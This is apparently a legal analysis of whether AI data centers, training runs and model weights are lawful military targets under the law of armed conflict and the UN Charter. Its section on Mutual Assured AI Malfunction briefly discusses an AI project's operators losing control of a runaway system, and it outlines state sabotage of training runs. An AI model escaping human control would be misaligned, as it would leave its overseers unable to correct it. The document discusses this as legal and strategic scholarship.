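The United States considers an object targetable if it contributes to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". According to Just Security's July analysis, this includes infrastructure whose earnings pay for the war. The standard example is oil that the enemy government exports to pay for weapons. The Pentagon defends this reading in its manual, arguing that an object need not contribute to a specific military operation.

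By the same logic, a state might try to justify bombing a commercial AI site by arguing that it earns money for the enemy. The argument would be strongest against a government that owned its AI industry and depended on it for income. Moffet and Travers note that Gulf states have invested in AI partly to diversify their economies.

The link is much weaker for a private company. Suppose a site brings in $10 billion a year, its owner pays $500 million of that in tax, and the government spends a fifth of its budget on the war. Only $100 million, or 1% of the revenue, funds the war, and the government could borrow that amount if the site were destroyed. A state oil company, by contrast, might give the government most of what it earns. So even a lawyer who accepts the American view could reasonably refuse to extend it to ordinary AI revenue.

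Most states and commentators reject the American view altogether. According to the July analysis, they consider the connection between revenue and military action too remote to be an effective contribution. Nearly every productive business in a country at war helps sustain the war by generating revenue, so the American view would also open bakeries and hairdressers to attack. These critics also doubt that attacking a source of revenue offers a definite military advantage, since the effect on the fighting depends on markets, national budgets and later decisions about what weapons to buy.

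These objections are convincing, and past attacks on oil facilities don't refute them. Alcala and Nasu observe that states have long treated refineries as military targets, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) cites NATO's report that it destroyed or significantly damaged every Yugoslav refinery in 1999. But a refinery makes fuel that an army can burn, so it can qualify as a military objective without any argument about revenue. An AI site that runs models for the army can also qualify through that use, whatever it earns from the public.

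The United States has a practical reason not to press its view here. Moffet and Travers put the number of data centers worldwide at over 12,000, with 45% in the United States. If revenue were enough to make a data center a target, American companies would own a large share of the new targets.

### How certain must the attacker be?

The Protocol presumes that an object is civilian in case of doubt. The United States used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual, which now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The change brought the United States closer to the Protocol, according to Articles of War's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*. The subtitle of Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023)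 calls the civilian presumption a "misnomer", which suggests that the change was controversial among military lawyers.

Neither version states the required certainty as a percentage. Klonowska and Schmitt describe doubt as a continuum from mere speculation to absolute certainty. The certainty required depends on the stakes, so an attacker may act on somewhat weaker evidence against a site that appears to be guiding missiles at the attacker's cities than against one that appears to store a catalogue of truck parts.

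The strongest evidence of military use is recent and specific to the building. An attacker might trace a dedicated cable from an army headquarters, intercept drone video being sent to the site, or have a source inside the company. A press release about a cloud contract would be much weaker evidence. Because attackers have a duty to verify the target, they can't rely on weak evidence when they can get better evidence.

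This is difficult in practice because cloud providers route work between locations according to demand and speed. Outsiders can't easily trace it to a particular building at a particular moment, as Buzatu (2026) explains in *Bombing Clouds*. She warns against ignoring the military work because civilians use the same facility. She also warns against treating the whole facility as military as soon as anyone suspects such work, an approach the presumption rules out.

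Under the presumption of civilian use, an army that scatters its work across commercial data centers may keep them all safe from a law-abiding enemy, because the enemy can't establish which ones the army is using. But without the presumption, that enemy could attack every large data center in the country on suspicion alone.

### An invented campus

In a hypothetical case, a company in a country at war runs a campus with three halls and one substation. Hall A uses 150 megawatts to train a commercial model. Hall B uses 100 megawatts, 95 to answer requests from the public and 5 to run target recognition for the army. Hall C uses 50 megawatts and works only for the armed forces, mainly on intelligence and planning. The substation supplies all 300 megawatts. A second campus, 200 kilometers away, has enough spare capacity to take over the 55 megawatts of military work within six hours. For now,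 we assume the enemy knows all of this.

| Part | Military load | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hall A | None of 150 MW | Civilian object |
| Hall B | 5 of 100 MW | Military objective on the majority view, if a six-hour interruption matters |
| Hall C | 50 of 50 MW | Military objective |
| Substation | 55 of 300 MW | Military objective only if cutting it off would interrupt military work |
| Second campus | None before a transfer | Civilian by present use; the halls that take over military work can then become military objectives |

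Hall A is civilian even though it is the largest hall and shares a fence with Hall C. On the majority view, the revenue it earns doesn't change that. Its status could change if it began training an update to a model that the army was already using. Whether the enemy could attack it because the army planned to use the finished model is a question of purpose.

Hall C is the easiest part of the campus to classify as a military objective, but Alcala and Nasu's doubt applies even here, because the second campus can take over all of its work. The doubt seems weaker than it would be for a stored file, because the army would still lose six hours of intelligence and planning, and 50 megawatts of chips that it could not quickly replace. It would also have used up its reserve, so another strike would hurt it more.

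Hall B is a much closer case. The army's 5 megawatts there run about 3,300 chips, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is enough for a lot of target recognition. But that is only about 9% of the army's computing on the campus, and the work can move elsewhere in six hours. Interrupting it would probably offer a definite military advantage during an offensive, but in a long lull it might offer so little that Hall B stayed civilian. On the minority view, the location of the chips also matters. If they fill a separate room that the enemy could attack alone, only that room is a military objective. If the company's software spreads the army's requests across every rack, the smallest target available to the enemy is the whole hall.

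The substation gives 18% of its power to military work, which is more than enough for an effective contribution. Whether it is a military objective then depends on the backup generators. If Hall C can run on its own generators for two days and the other halls have none, an attack on the substation would stop the commercial training and the public service while Hall C kept running. The army would lose only its 5 megawatts in Hall B, for six hours at most. If Hall C had no generators either, the same attack would stop all 55 megawatts, and the substation would be a military objective in its own right. The effects on Hall A and the public would still count in the proportionality assessment.

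The second campus is civilian by use while its spare capacity is idle. Once the army moves its work there, the halls that run it make an effective contribution to military action, and they stop doing so if the army moves the work back. If the army already keeps a live copy of its intelligence there, part of the campus is in military use before any attack.

In a real war, the enemy would rarely know this much. If it knew only that the army used one of the three halls, and could not find out which, it could not lawfully bomb all three to be sure of hitting it. Each hall would have a one-in-three chance of being the military one, and the presumption of civilian use would protect it until the enemy had better information.

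## Can a center be attacked for what its models may do later?

Hall A on the invented campus trained a commercial model and did no work for the army, so its present use was civilian. To justify bombing it, an enemy would have to argue that the army might later take over the chips, or that the finished model might be useful in war. The definition of a military objective allows some arguments of this kind, mainly through the word "purpose", but lawyers disagree about how far it goes. Ukraine's attacks on the sites of Yandex's supercomputers did not settle the question, because Ukraine never tried to justify them by what Yandex was training.

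### Evidence of a future use

The purpose criterion exists so that an attacker doesn't have to wait until the enemy puts an object to military use. Michael Schmitt, who wrote Just Security's July analysis, considers the criterion indispensable for this reason but also easy to abuse, because an attacker can only infer what the enemy will do. He requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily. Worst-case assumptions and the mere possibility of conversion do not meet this standard.

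Schmitt cites *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a report by an International Law Association study group he belonged to. The group calls for clear indications of the enemy's intention, such as a decision the enemy has made but not yet carried out. The information must concern a specific object rather than a class of objects, but it need not amount to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

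The group illustrates this with the Falklands war of 1982, when the British government issued an order about requisitioning merchant ships to carry troops and equipment. If the order only gave the government a general power, it did not turn every British merchant ship into a military objective. A ship became a military objective by purpose only when it was possible to tell that the government would take that particular ship. Similarly, if a government gave itself the power to commandeer computing in wartime, its enemy would still have to find out which data center the government meant to take.

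A building can also qualify as a military objective before it is finished. Ethiopian aircraft bombed the Hirgigo power plant in Eritrea in 2000, while it was under construction. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that the plant contributed to military action by purpose, because Eritrea intended it to supply a major port and naval facility. The study group rejects the Commission's remarks about pressure to end a war, but it does not dispute this finding. If a defence ministry has reserved two halls of a data center for its targeting systems, an enemy already at war with that state would not have to wait until the center opens to attack it.

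In their March analysis, Klonowska and Schmitt seem to set a slightly higher standard, because they ask whether armed forces will "almost certainly" use the site. An intelligence officer who puts the odds of such use at three in four might be able to recommend a strike under the study group's wording, but probably not under Klonowska and Schmitt's.

### Could computing power alone be enough?

Alcala and Nasu go further than Schmitt, because they think a data center may qualify as a military objective even when no armed force is using it. Besides their point about contracts, they think servers might qualify because of specific capabilities that could serve a military interest. In their view, an attacker may regard computers with exceptional processing power as a reserve the enemy could draw on for real-time battlefield simulations.

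They call such objects "dual-purpose" instead of dual-use because their military function is still latent. They apply the same idea to satellites that remove debris but could damage other satellites, and to 3D printers, which can switch from making prosthetics to making fighter jet parts when someone loads a different file. In their view, refineries too have long been treated as targets because of their design or latent potential.

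This argument appeals to what the machine is, but it works better as an argument about purpose than about nature. Alcala and Nasu themselves think that a data center's buildings and support systems are unlikely to be military objectives by nature unless they form an integral part of military infrastructure. The chips in a commercial data hall are as suited to designing medicines as to simulating battles. Such a hall also cannot become a military objective by nature just for the duration of a war. Some experts once proposed such a temporary category for factories, railways and power stations, but the International Law Association group unanimously found no legal basis for it.

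Their example of exceptional computing is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that supports simulations for the American nuclear stockpile. It shows how much a very powerful computer can do for a state's weapons program. But it is of limited help in deciding whether a center can be attacked for what its models may do later, because El Capitan already does this work and an attacker would not need to argue from its potential.

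The best argument for allowing an attack based on possible later use is that an army could move into a commercial AI data center in an afternoon, so an attacker who waits for evidence may get it too late. For example, if air strikes had destroyed all the army's own computing and only one comparable commercial site were left in the country, the army would very likely use it.

But in that case the attacker may be able to satisfy Schmitt's test too, because it knows more than the number of chips. It knows that the army urgently needs computing and has nowhere else to get it, and one intercepted order might provide the remaining evidence. The two positions give different answers when the attacker knows only that a site is powerful, and there Schmitt's is more convincing. Every frontier AI data center is powerful, so that fact doesn't reveal the enemy's plans for this one. Waiting is also less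 of a disadvantage than it first appears, since an army that moves into a data center will usually stay long enough for the attacker to strike it there.

Alcala and Nasu do warn against presuming that such infrastructure is targetable, and they require a good faith judgment on both parts of the test. They also have doubts about targets that the enemy can easily replace. Oddly, this means that a country with 20 large AI sites that have no military customer might keep the protection of all of them, while a country with only one such site could lose it.

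### Three training runs

To compare the positions, suppose a country is at war and one of its companies is using a large data center for a 90-day training run. Whether the center is a lawful target depends on what the company is training and for whom.

In the first case, the company is training a general model and has no military customer. In Schmitt's view, the site is civilian. He gives the example of a warehouse of electronic parts that could be used in drones but that the military has not bought or otherwise secured. Both the parts and the warehouse remain civilian, and a half-trained model that an army might someday want is similar. Klonowska and Schmitt would reach the same result, because they require current or planned military use of the data center. Alcala and Nasu would probably agree in most wars, but their argument could permit an attack if the site is the enemy's only reserve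 of high-power computing.

In the second case, the army has agreed to adopt the general model once it is ready. If the army plans to run the model in the same halls, the site can qualify by purpose on any of these views. But the army may instead plan to copy the finished model to its own network, in which case it intends to use the model but not the site. The better argument for an attack would then be that the site is already in military use, because it is making something for the army, like a truck factory with an army order. Schmitt's warehouse example supports this argument. He regards a warehouse that regularly passes parts to the military as contributing to military action, and he includes parts that are destined for the military but still on the shelf.

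The agreement must be firm, and the army must want the model for more than office paperwork. Klonowska and Schmitt do not consider past training enough, so the site loses this connection to the war, and can no longer be attacked on this basis, once the army has its copy, unless the site goes on to train updates.

An attack before that date may achieve less than the attacker hopes, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. Suppose the attack comes on day 60 and the latest copy stored elsewhere dates from day 56. If the company immediately finds a replacement site with half the computing power, the remaining 34 days of training take 68 days, and the model is ready on day 128 instead of day 90. This 38-day delay is a definite military advantage if the army needs the model for an offensive on day 100. If the army already has a model that works almost as well, the advantage is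 much harder to identify.

In the third case, the company is training a model for weapons or cyber operations, such as one that finds weaknesses in the enemy's air defence networks. The site is already doing military work, so all three positions allow an attack during the training run if it would bring a definite military advantage. Once training is over and the army has the model, Klonowska and Schmitt's limit applies here too, and the site does not remain a target merely because it trained the model.

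It may be difficult to tell a weapons model from a general one. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on how states should regulate AI weapons, proposes looking at intention and effects. It argues that people can turn a model into a weapon by developing, modifying or deploying it to produce military effects, but that its architecture and training compute do not make it one. The paper does not deal with targeting, but its approach is close to Schmitt's. A company has not trained a weapon just because its general coding model proves very good at breaking into computers. If the army then pays for another week of training on enemy networks, that training can make the site a military objective.

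### Weapons factories and research laboratories

Arms factories are the clearest comparison for the third case. The manual on air and missile warfare that the International Law Association group discusses lists them as military objectives by nature. A shell factory is built to supply armed forces, and destroying it deprives them of future shells. A defence ministry's own site for training weapons models might belong in the same category, but a commercial data hall that the ministry rents for one training run does not.

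Research laboratories are harder to classify because their results may arrive long after the war. The ICRC treated weapons research as a possible target as early as 1956, when it included research centers for developing weapons in a list of military objectives for a set of rules that states never adopted. But the modern definition also requires a definite military advantage. An attacker would gain little from destroying a laboratory whose new kind of radar is ten years away if the war will probably end in two years.

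A training run shares features with both. As with research, the developers can't be sure how good the model will be. But if the run succeeds, the army can have the model within days, because copying it requires no production line. An attacker therefore has a stronger case against a site that is training a weapons model than against most weapons laboratories, as long as the army has decided to use the result. Basic research on better learning methods is much closer to the ten-year radar, even if it runs on the same chips.

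### Stopping a rival before it succeeds

Some strategists think states will attack AI projects well before any army has made such a decision. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

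*Superintelligence Strategy* warns above all of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Its example is a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The leading state might then invent weapons that undermine its rivals' nuclear forces, for example by locating their submarines. Or it might lose control of its AI, with disastrous results for everyone. Rivals would find both possibilities intolerable and would try to disable the project first.

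Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of escalating methods. A state starts with espionage, then secretly degrades the training run, then openly launches cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and then bombs the data center or its power plant. The last step is wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They recommend building large AI data centers far from cities and want inspections so that states can tell dangerous projects from sites that only serve consumers.

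Critics have mostly questioned whether this would work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect to be disempowered at about 70%, the chance that it would then act at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down at 60%, which gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. He also points out that there is no definite point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

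That makes mistakes likely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China could mistake each other's normal AI activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the situation would become dangerously unstable if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would be left. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

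Some proposals do without the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, whatever the pace of progress. Even if MAIM worked as its supporters hope, a state that bombed a data center would still need a legal basis.

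### Is preventing a shift in power a "definite military advantage"?

If the two states are already at war, the attack only has to comply with targeting law. The strategic argument may not meet the first part of the test, which requires the data center to contribute to military action. MAIM targets a project because of what it may become. A company that automates its research to sell better software makes no contribution to military action, however quickly it advances. Under Schmitt's approach, the attacker would need evidence that the armed forces intend to use the site or its product.

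The second part of the test is no easier to meet, because only a military advantage counts, and a rival's gain in power usually combines military elements, such as new weapons, with non-military ones, such as faster economic growth. The advantage must also be definite. The proportionality rule refers to a "concrete and direct" advantage, which excludes remote gains at some unknown time in the future, and the International Law Association group sees no good reason to treat "definite" differently on this point.

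A military advantage can count even if it comes after the attack. During the Second World War, the Allies made feigned attacks elsewhere to help their forces land in Normandy. The benefit came at a different time and place, but the Allies had planned for it and knew what it was. A state that bombs a training run to prevent superintelligence would have to justify the attack by pointing to a weapon that nobody has designed and that would appear at an unknown date.

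The uncertainty also accumulates. Suppose the attacker thinks each of four steps has a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones happen: the project succeeds, the army gets the model, the army turns it into a decisive weapon, and the army uses that weapon against the attacker. The chance of all four is about 13%. The definition of a military objective does not depend on expected losses, even though a strategist could reasonably say that a 13% risk of national destruction is far too high.

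One legal argument for MAIM that deserves more attention is that enormous stakes might make up for weak evidence, since Klonowska and Schmitt accept that a target's value affects how much doubt an attacker may tolerate. But their point concerns doubt about facts, such as whether the army is using a particular hall. If it also allowed an attacker to count speculative advantages, any sufficiently frightening possibility would make a civilian laboratory a target, including one that studies viruses.

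Fear of losing control of AI is an even weaker basis for classifying a data center as a military objective. A strike that stopped a runaway system might save the whole world, including the country under attack, but it would not necessarily weaken the enemy's armed forces. The benefit is therefore hard to describe as a military advantage.

The site of an advanced AI project could qualify as a military objective under the ordinary test if the armed forces were running the project and expected it to give them a cyberweapon within weeks, for use in the current war. In that case, the attacker would not need any theory about superintelligence.

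### Striking in peacetime

MAIM is mainly meant for peacetime, and a state at peace must first satisfy *jus ad bellum*. Unless the Security Council has authorized force or the other state has consented to it, the attacker will normally have to claim self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and training a model is not one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, try to close this gap. They argue that states could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an "act of war", and that a state would see a rival's sole access to it as an "imminent threat" to its existence. But "act of war" is not the Charter's test, and the imminence requirement in the law of self-defence applies to an attack, whereas they describe an imminent capability.

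The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes self-defence as a response to an actual or imminent armed attack. Some states don't accept that an imminent attack is enough. The classic test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A state could plausibly meet this standard if operators in a neighbouring country had loaded a finished model with orders to wreck its power grid tonight, but not if they had only begun an eight-month training run that may produce a model capable of doing so. Lawyers often call force against an imminent attack pre-emptive and force against a more distant threat preventive, though writers on AI strategy tend to mix the two words.

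Some lawyers judge imminence by the last good opportunity to stop an attack more than by how soon the attack would come. This is probably the best argument available to a state that fears a rival's AI, since it could say that once a recursion begins there will be no time to respond. But it would still need evidence that the rival means to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja rely instead on mistrust, pointing out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. That is surely true, but nearly all rivals distrust each other, and distrust does not show that any of them is about to attack.

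### Osirak and Resolution 487

The closest precedent is the Israeli air strike of 7 June 1981 that destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet put into operation. Israel said it was defending itself because Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons against it. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, strongly condemning the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The Council recognized Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel.

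A state that bombed a rival's training site in peacetime would make almost the same argument Israel made. The site would be officially civilian and, in the relevant sense, unfinished, and the danger would come from a weapon the rival might build and might use. If the Council's reasoning still holds, the strike would be illegal.

The precedent is an imperfect fit for AI, because Iraq had accepted international inspections of its nuclear sites and the Council was concerned that the attack threatened the whole inspection system. AI has no equivalent system. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that the United States found a violation only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that view, a state that had repeatedly asked to inspect a dangerous AI project and been refused would have a somewhat better case than Israel had. Britain objected more broadly that Iraq had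 not attacked Israel and that there was no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. That objection would apply to AI projects with or without inspections.

States have also reacted less firmly since then. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. But silence is weak evidence that states consider something lawful. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* also notes that the doctrines of preventive self-defence that followed September 11 were legally contested. It is too early to say that later practice has overturned the 1981 position.

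Osirak also shows that the main legal question depends on whether a war is already under way. Iranian jets had bombed the same site in September 1980, about a week after Iraq invaded Iran. Iran was already defending itself, so the main question was whether the reactor was a military objective. Israel, however, had to justify using force at all.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty. Under its Article XII, member states would accept in advance that certain "Protective Actions" against superintelligence projects, including military strikes on AI hardware, are not aggression. The draft cites the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, but those powers support a collective decision, not a strike that one state chooses to make. Under Article 103 of the Charter, obligations under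 the Charter also prevail over those in other treaties. The draft may offer a basis for action among states that have consented, but it would not bind a country that never joined or legalize an attack on a project there.

### After the first strike

A single strike is enough to start an international armed conflict, so the targeting rules would apply to a state that bombed a foreign AI site even if the two countries were at peace when it launched the attack. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran's attacks in the Gulf undeniably began armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain.

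The strike would have to comply with both the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict. According to the Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting*, striking something that is not a military objective violates the conditions of self-defence as well as the law of armed conflict. If the site was training cyberweapons for the army, it might be a military objective, but bombing it could still be an illegal use of force.

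The law is less clear on the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder. The International Law Association group does not regard merely intruding into a computer system or downloading its contents as an attack, so stealing a model would not count as one. Wrecking the cooling system so that the chips burn out probably would. Sabotage that only makes a training run go badly falls between these cases. The ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, which Just Security discusses, leaves open whether states will treat such sabotage as armed force. The law is therefore least settled on the method that Hendrycks and his co-authors would like states to rely on because it leaves few traces.

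An open physical attack would also expose the attacker to counterattack. If the United States bombed a Chinese training site, China could claim self-defense and, in the conflict that followed, could treat American data centers that run models for the Pentagon as military objectives.

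## Are model weights and other data "objects" that the law protects?

An attacker can destroy an AI model without damaging the data center that holds it. Suppose a state at war breaks into the network of a civilian company in the enemy country and erases the weights of a model that took three months to train. The chips still work and nobody is hurt, but the company may have lost its most valuable possession. Whether the targeting rules forbid this depends largely on whether the weights count as an "object".

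Additional Protocol I protects civilian objects from attacks, which it defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". If data are not objects, erasing them destroys nothing that these rules protect, and if no machine breaks either, there may have been no attack. The attacker would then not need to show that the model helped the enemy's army. Even when a data center is a lawful target, the proportionality rule requires the attacker to weigh damage to civilian objects. If data are not objects, the loss of civilian files in the building might not count, although deaths resulting from that loss would.

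Other rules would still limit the attacker. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks. Medical units also have special protection. Even Israel, which denies that data are objects, mentions this protection as a limit on tampering with data. That protection should cover a diagnostic model that a hospital relies on.

Article 48 of the Protocol goes further and requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives. CCDCOE takes "operations" to include those below the level of an attack. On that reading, Article 48 would seem to prohibit erasing a civilian company's model, whatever the status of the weights. But not everyone accepts that this part of Article 48 is customary law. "Operations" also can't cover everything an army does, because armies may lawfully spy on civilians and aim propaganda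 at them.

### The Tallinn experts and the word "object"

The Tallinn Manual is a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by a group of experts led by Michael Schmitt. The first edition appeared in 2013 and the second, Tallinn Manual 2.0, in 2017. The manual is not legally binding, but states often explain their positions by agreeing or disagreeing with it.

Rule 100 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition defines military objectives. In the commentary, most of the experts concluded that data are not objects, because the ordinary meaning of "object" is something material, visible and tangible. They took "visible and tangible" from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I. A minority had already objected in the first edition that, on this view, an attacker could delete valuable civilian datasets without breaking the targeting rules. The majority replied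 that this was an argument about what the law ought to be.

*Military Objectives 2.0* (Mačák 2015) argues that the majority misread the 1987 commentary, which was distinguishing things an army can attack from aims such as victory. The commentary mentions computers only twice, once to remark that a computer's memory could now hold all the law of armed conflict, so it is very unlikely that it was meant to exclude data from that law. This argument is convincing. Schmitt later wrote that the "visible and tangible" test had influenced the experts but had not decided the matter.

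Mačák also points to the French and Spanish texts of the Protocol, which are as authoritative as the English one. They use the word *bien*, meaning a good or a piece of property, and some French-speaking legal systems divide *biens* into tangible and intangible ones. This evidence is weaker, because intangible property also includes debts and patents, which an army cannot attack.

A harder question is whether "object" must keep its 1977 meaning. The International Court of Justice held in 2009 that states that use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration are presumed to intend its meaning to evolve. "Object" is a very generic term, so this presumption could apply to it. Schmitt and other opposing lawyers give more weight to what the drafters would have understood by the word and deny that its meaning has changed since.

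### Testing the case for data

Mačák's argument from context starts with the definition of a military objective, which refers to "destruction, capture or neutralization". An object must therefore be something an attacker can do these things to. Data qualify because a dataset, like a bridge, is intact, damaged or gone regardless of what anyone believes, whereas the state of a population's morale is a matter of judgement. This is especially clear for model weights, because a developer can use a short digital fingerprint of the file to check whether even one number has changed.

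Data could also come within the rules as a military objective that is not an object. Article 52(2) leaves room for such objectives because it limits military objectives to certain things only "in so far as objects are concerned". Mačák considers putting data in this category and rejects the idea. The category otherwise consists of people, and the tests for attacking people, such as whether someone is a combatant, make no sense for a file.

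Mačák argues that because the Protocol exists to protect civilians, a reading that exposes civilian data to attack defeats its purpose. His example is from 2013, when Syrian hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. Share values briefly fell by $136 billion. This is a poor example, because the hackers published a lie and the losses came from traders who believed it. Mačák says that misusing data might not count as harming the data. A better example is the civil registry in CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, where an armed group erases a state's records for voting, taxes and social benefits. If data are not objects, the rule against attacking civilian objects does not forbid this.

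Schmitt's *The Notion of 'Objects' during Cyber Operations* (2015) replied to Mačák and another critic. One of Schmitt's long-standing objections is that treating all data as objects would prohibit too much, including an operation that "deletes an innocuous e-mail". Mačák answers by comparing the e-mail to a paper letter. Nobody doubts that a letter is an object, yet an army can lawfully destroy a post office that the enemy has occupied, because the letters inside count as incidental damage.

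That answer works better for e-mails than for propaganda. States often deface or replace enemy websites, and on Mačák's view they would be deliberately altering civilian objects. CCDCOE suggests that long practice may have created an exception for psychological operations. Such an exception would save the theory, but its supporters would have to prove the exception from state practice.

Mačák's argument is also weaker for states that are not party to the Protocol. The rules of interpretation he uses govern treaties, while the United States, Israel and Iran are bound on this point only by custom. He argues that logic and purpose can also guide the interpretation of custom, and cites Judge Tanaka of the International Court of Justice, but Tanaka was writing in dissent. For these three states, what governments do and what they say they are legally obliged to do matter more.

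### Are weights code or content?

According to Mačák, the other critic, Heather Harrison Dinniss, confines her argument in *The Nature of Objects* to "operational-level data", or code, and leaves out "content-level data" such as records. Mačák objects that this excludes files that are plainly military or plainly civilian, such as an army's weapons logs and a government's tax records. Her distinction would also mean that a land registry's software was an object but its list of who owns which house was not.

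Weights fall between code and content. No programmer wrote them as instructions, but they function more like code because a computer running the model multiplies its inputs by them. The company's training text and images are content, as are its records of customers' conversations. Under Dinniss's approach, erasing the weights would probably count as destroying an object, but erasing the training data would not, even if the company needed both to stay in business.

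The ICRC's emphasis leads almost to the opposite result, because it is most concerned about essential civilian data. Its examples are mainly content: medical and biometric data, tax records, bank accounts, companies' client files and election lists. That list covers an AI company's customer files but not its model weights. There would be a good case for treating a model's weights as essential if hospitals or power companies depended on it, but a much weaker case if it wrote advertising copy.

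Weights also differ from bridges because identical copies can exist in many places. If each copy is a separate object, an attacker that erases one of 50 has destroyed a civilian object, even though the company can replace it from any of the other 49. If the object is the model itself, the attacker has destroyed nothing until the last copy is gone. The first reading seems better because the definition of a military objective refers to an object's location and use, which can differ between copies. When an army runs its own copy of a commercial model to find targets, that copy can be a military objective while the copy that serves the public remains civilian.

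### Where states stand on data

Few governments have taken a position on whether data are objects. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report from the United Nations disarmament research institute, found that 36 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, but only 11 had addressed the status of data. Of those 11, seven treated data as objects, two did not, and two thought the question needed more study.

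| State | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2013 | Protection of civilian objects extends to civilian data |
| Denmark | 2016, 2023 | Data are not objects |
| France | 2019 | Distinction protects content such as bank and medical data |
| Israel | 2020 | Only tangible things are objects |
| Chile | 2020 | Data are not objects |
| Finland | 2020 | Armed forces must take constant care to protect civilian data |
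| Germany | 2021 | Data stocks can be civilian objects and can become military targets |
| Romania | 2021 | Preliminary view that attackers may target only data that are military objectives |
| Brazil, Switzerland | 2021 | Undecided |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Civilian datasets have protection, including corporate data |
| Austria | 2024 | Civilian data have protection unless they become a military objective |
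| Colombia | 2025 | Same as Austria |

The table combines the states named by Biggio and Kastelic with those listed by CCDCOE. It has more than 11 entries, probably because Norway's view comes from a military manual and Chile's from an answer to a regional questionnaire. CCDCOE counts Finland among the states that treat data as objects, but Finland may not belong there. The duty of constant care applies to every military operation, so a state could accept Finland's sentence about that duty and still hold that data are not objects.

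Biggio and Kastelic note that states sharing Denmark's position still accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical objects. Both Denmark and Germany would therefore regard deleting the data used to keep aircraft apart as an attack.

Three of the four newest positions favour protection, so opinion may be moving that way. But even if all 11 states in Biggio and Kastelic's count agreed, they would make up less than 6% of UN members, far too few to establish a customary rule. Israel is the only state reported to have struck data centers in 2026 for which CCDCOE lists a position on data. CCDCOE lists none for the United States or China, where much of the world's frontier AI is developed.

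The ICRC acknowledges that the status of civilian data is unresolved. It argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would create "an important protection gap", and it wants states to agree that the rules on hostilities cover such data. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, the ICRC warned a new UN forum in July 2026 against cyber operations that target critical civilian data. Kozyulin (2026), writing in a Russian journal, also calls on states to clarify the status of data as protected objects.

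### Is disabling a computer an attack?

A state that denies that data are objects might still protect a model indirectly. Erasing the weights stops the servers from running the model, and some states regard that loss of function as damage to the servers themselves.

In its 2020 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, Israel says that only an operation expected to cause death, injury or more than minimal physical damage is an attack. Shutting down the electricity at a military airfield would be an attack if the attacker expected an aircraft to crash as a result, but the power cut alone would not. Denmark also requires physical harm. The first Tallinn Manual goes slightly further and counts a loss of function as damage if repairing it means replacing physical parts.

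France goes further still and considers a cyber operation an attack if the equipment can no longer provide the service it was installed for, even temporarily, as long as the victim has to do something to restore it, such as reinstalling a network. Costa Rica said in 2023 that encrypting files for ransom would also be an attack, even though the effect is reversible. Ireland took the broad view the same year, and Colombia and Slovenia followed in 2025. The ICRC agrees with them that disabling a computer is an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or software.

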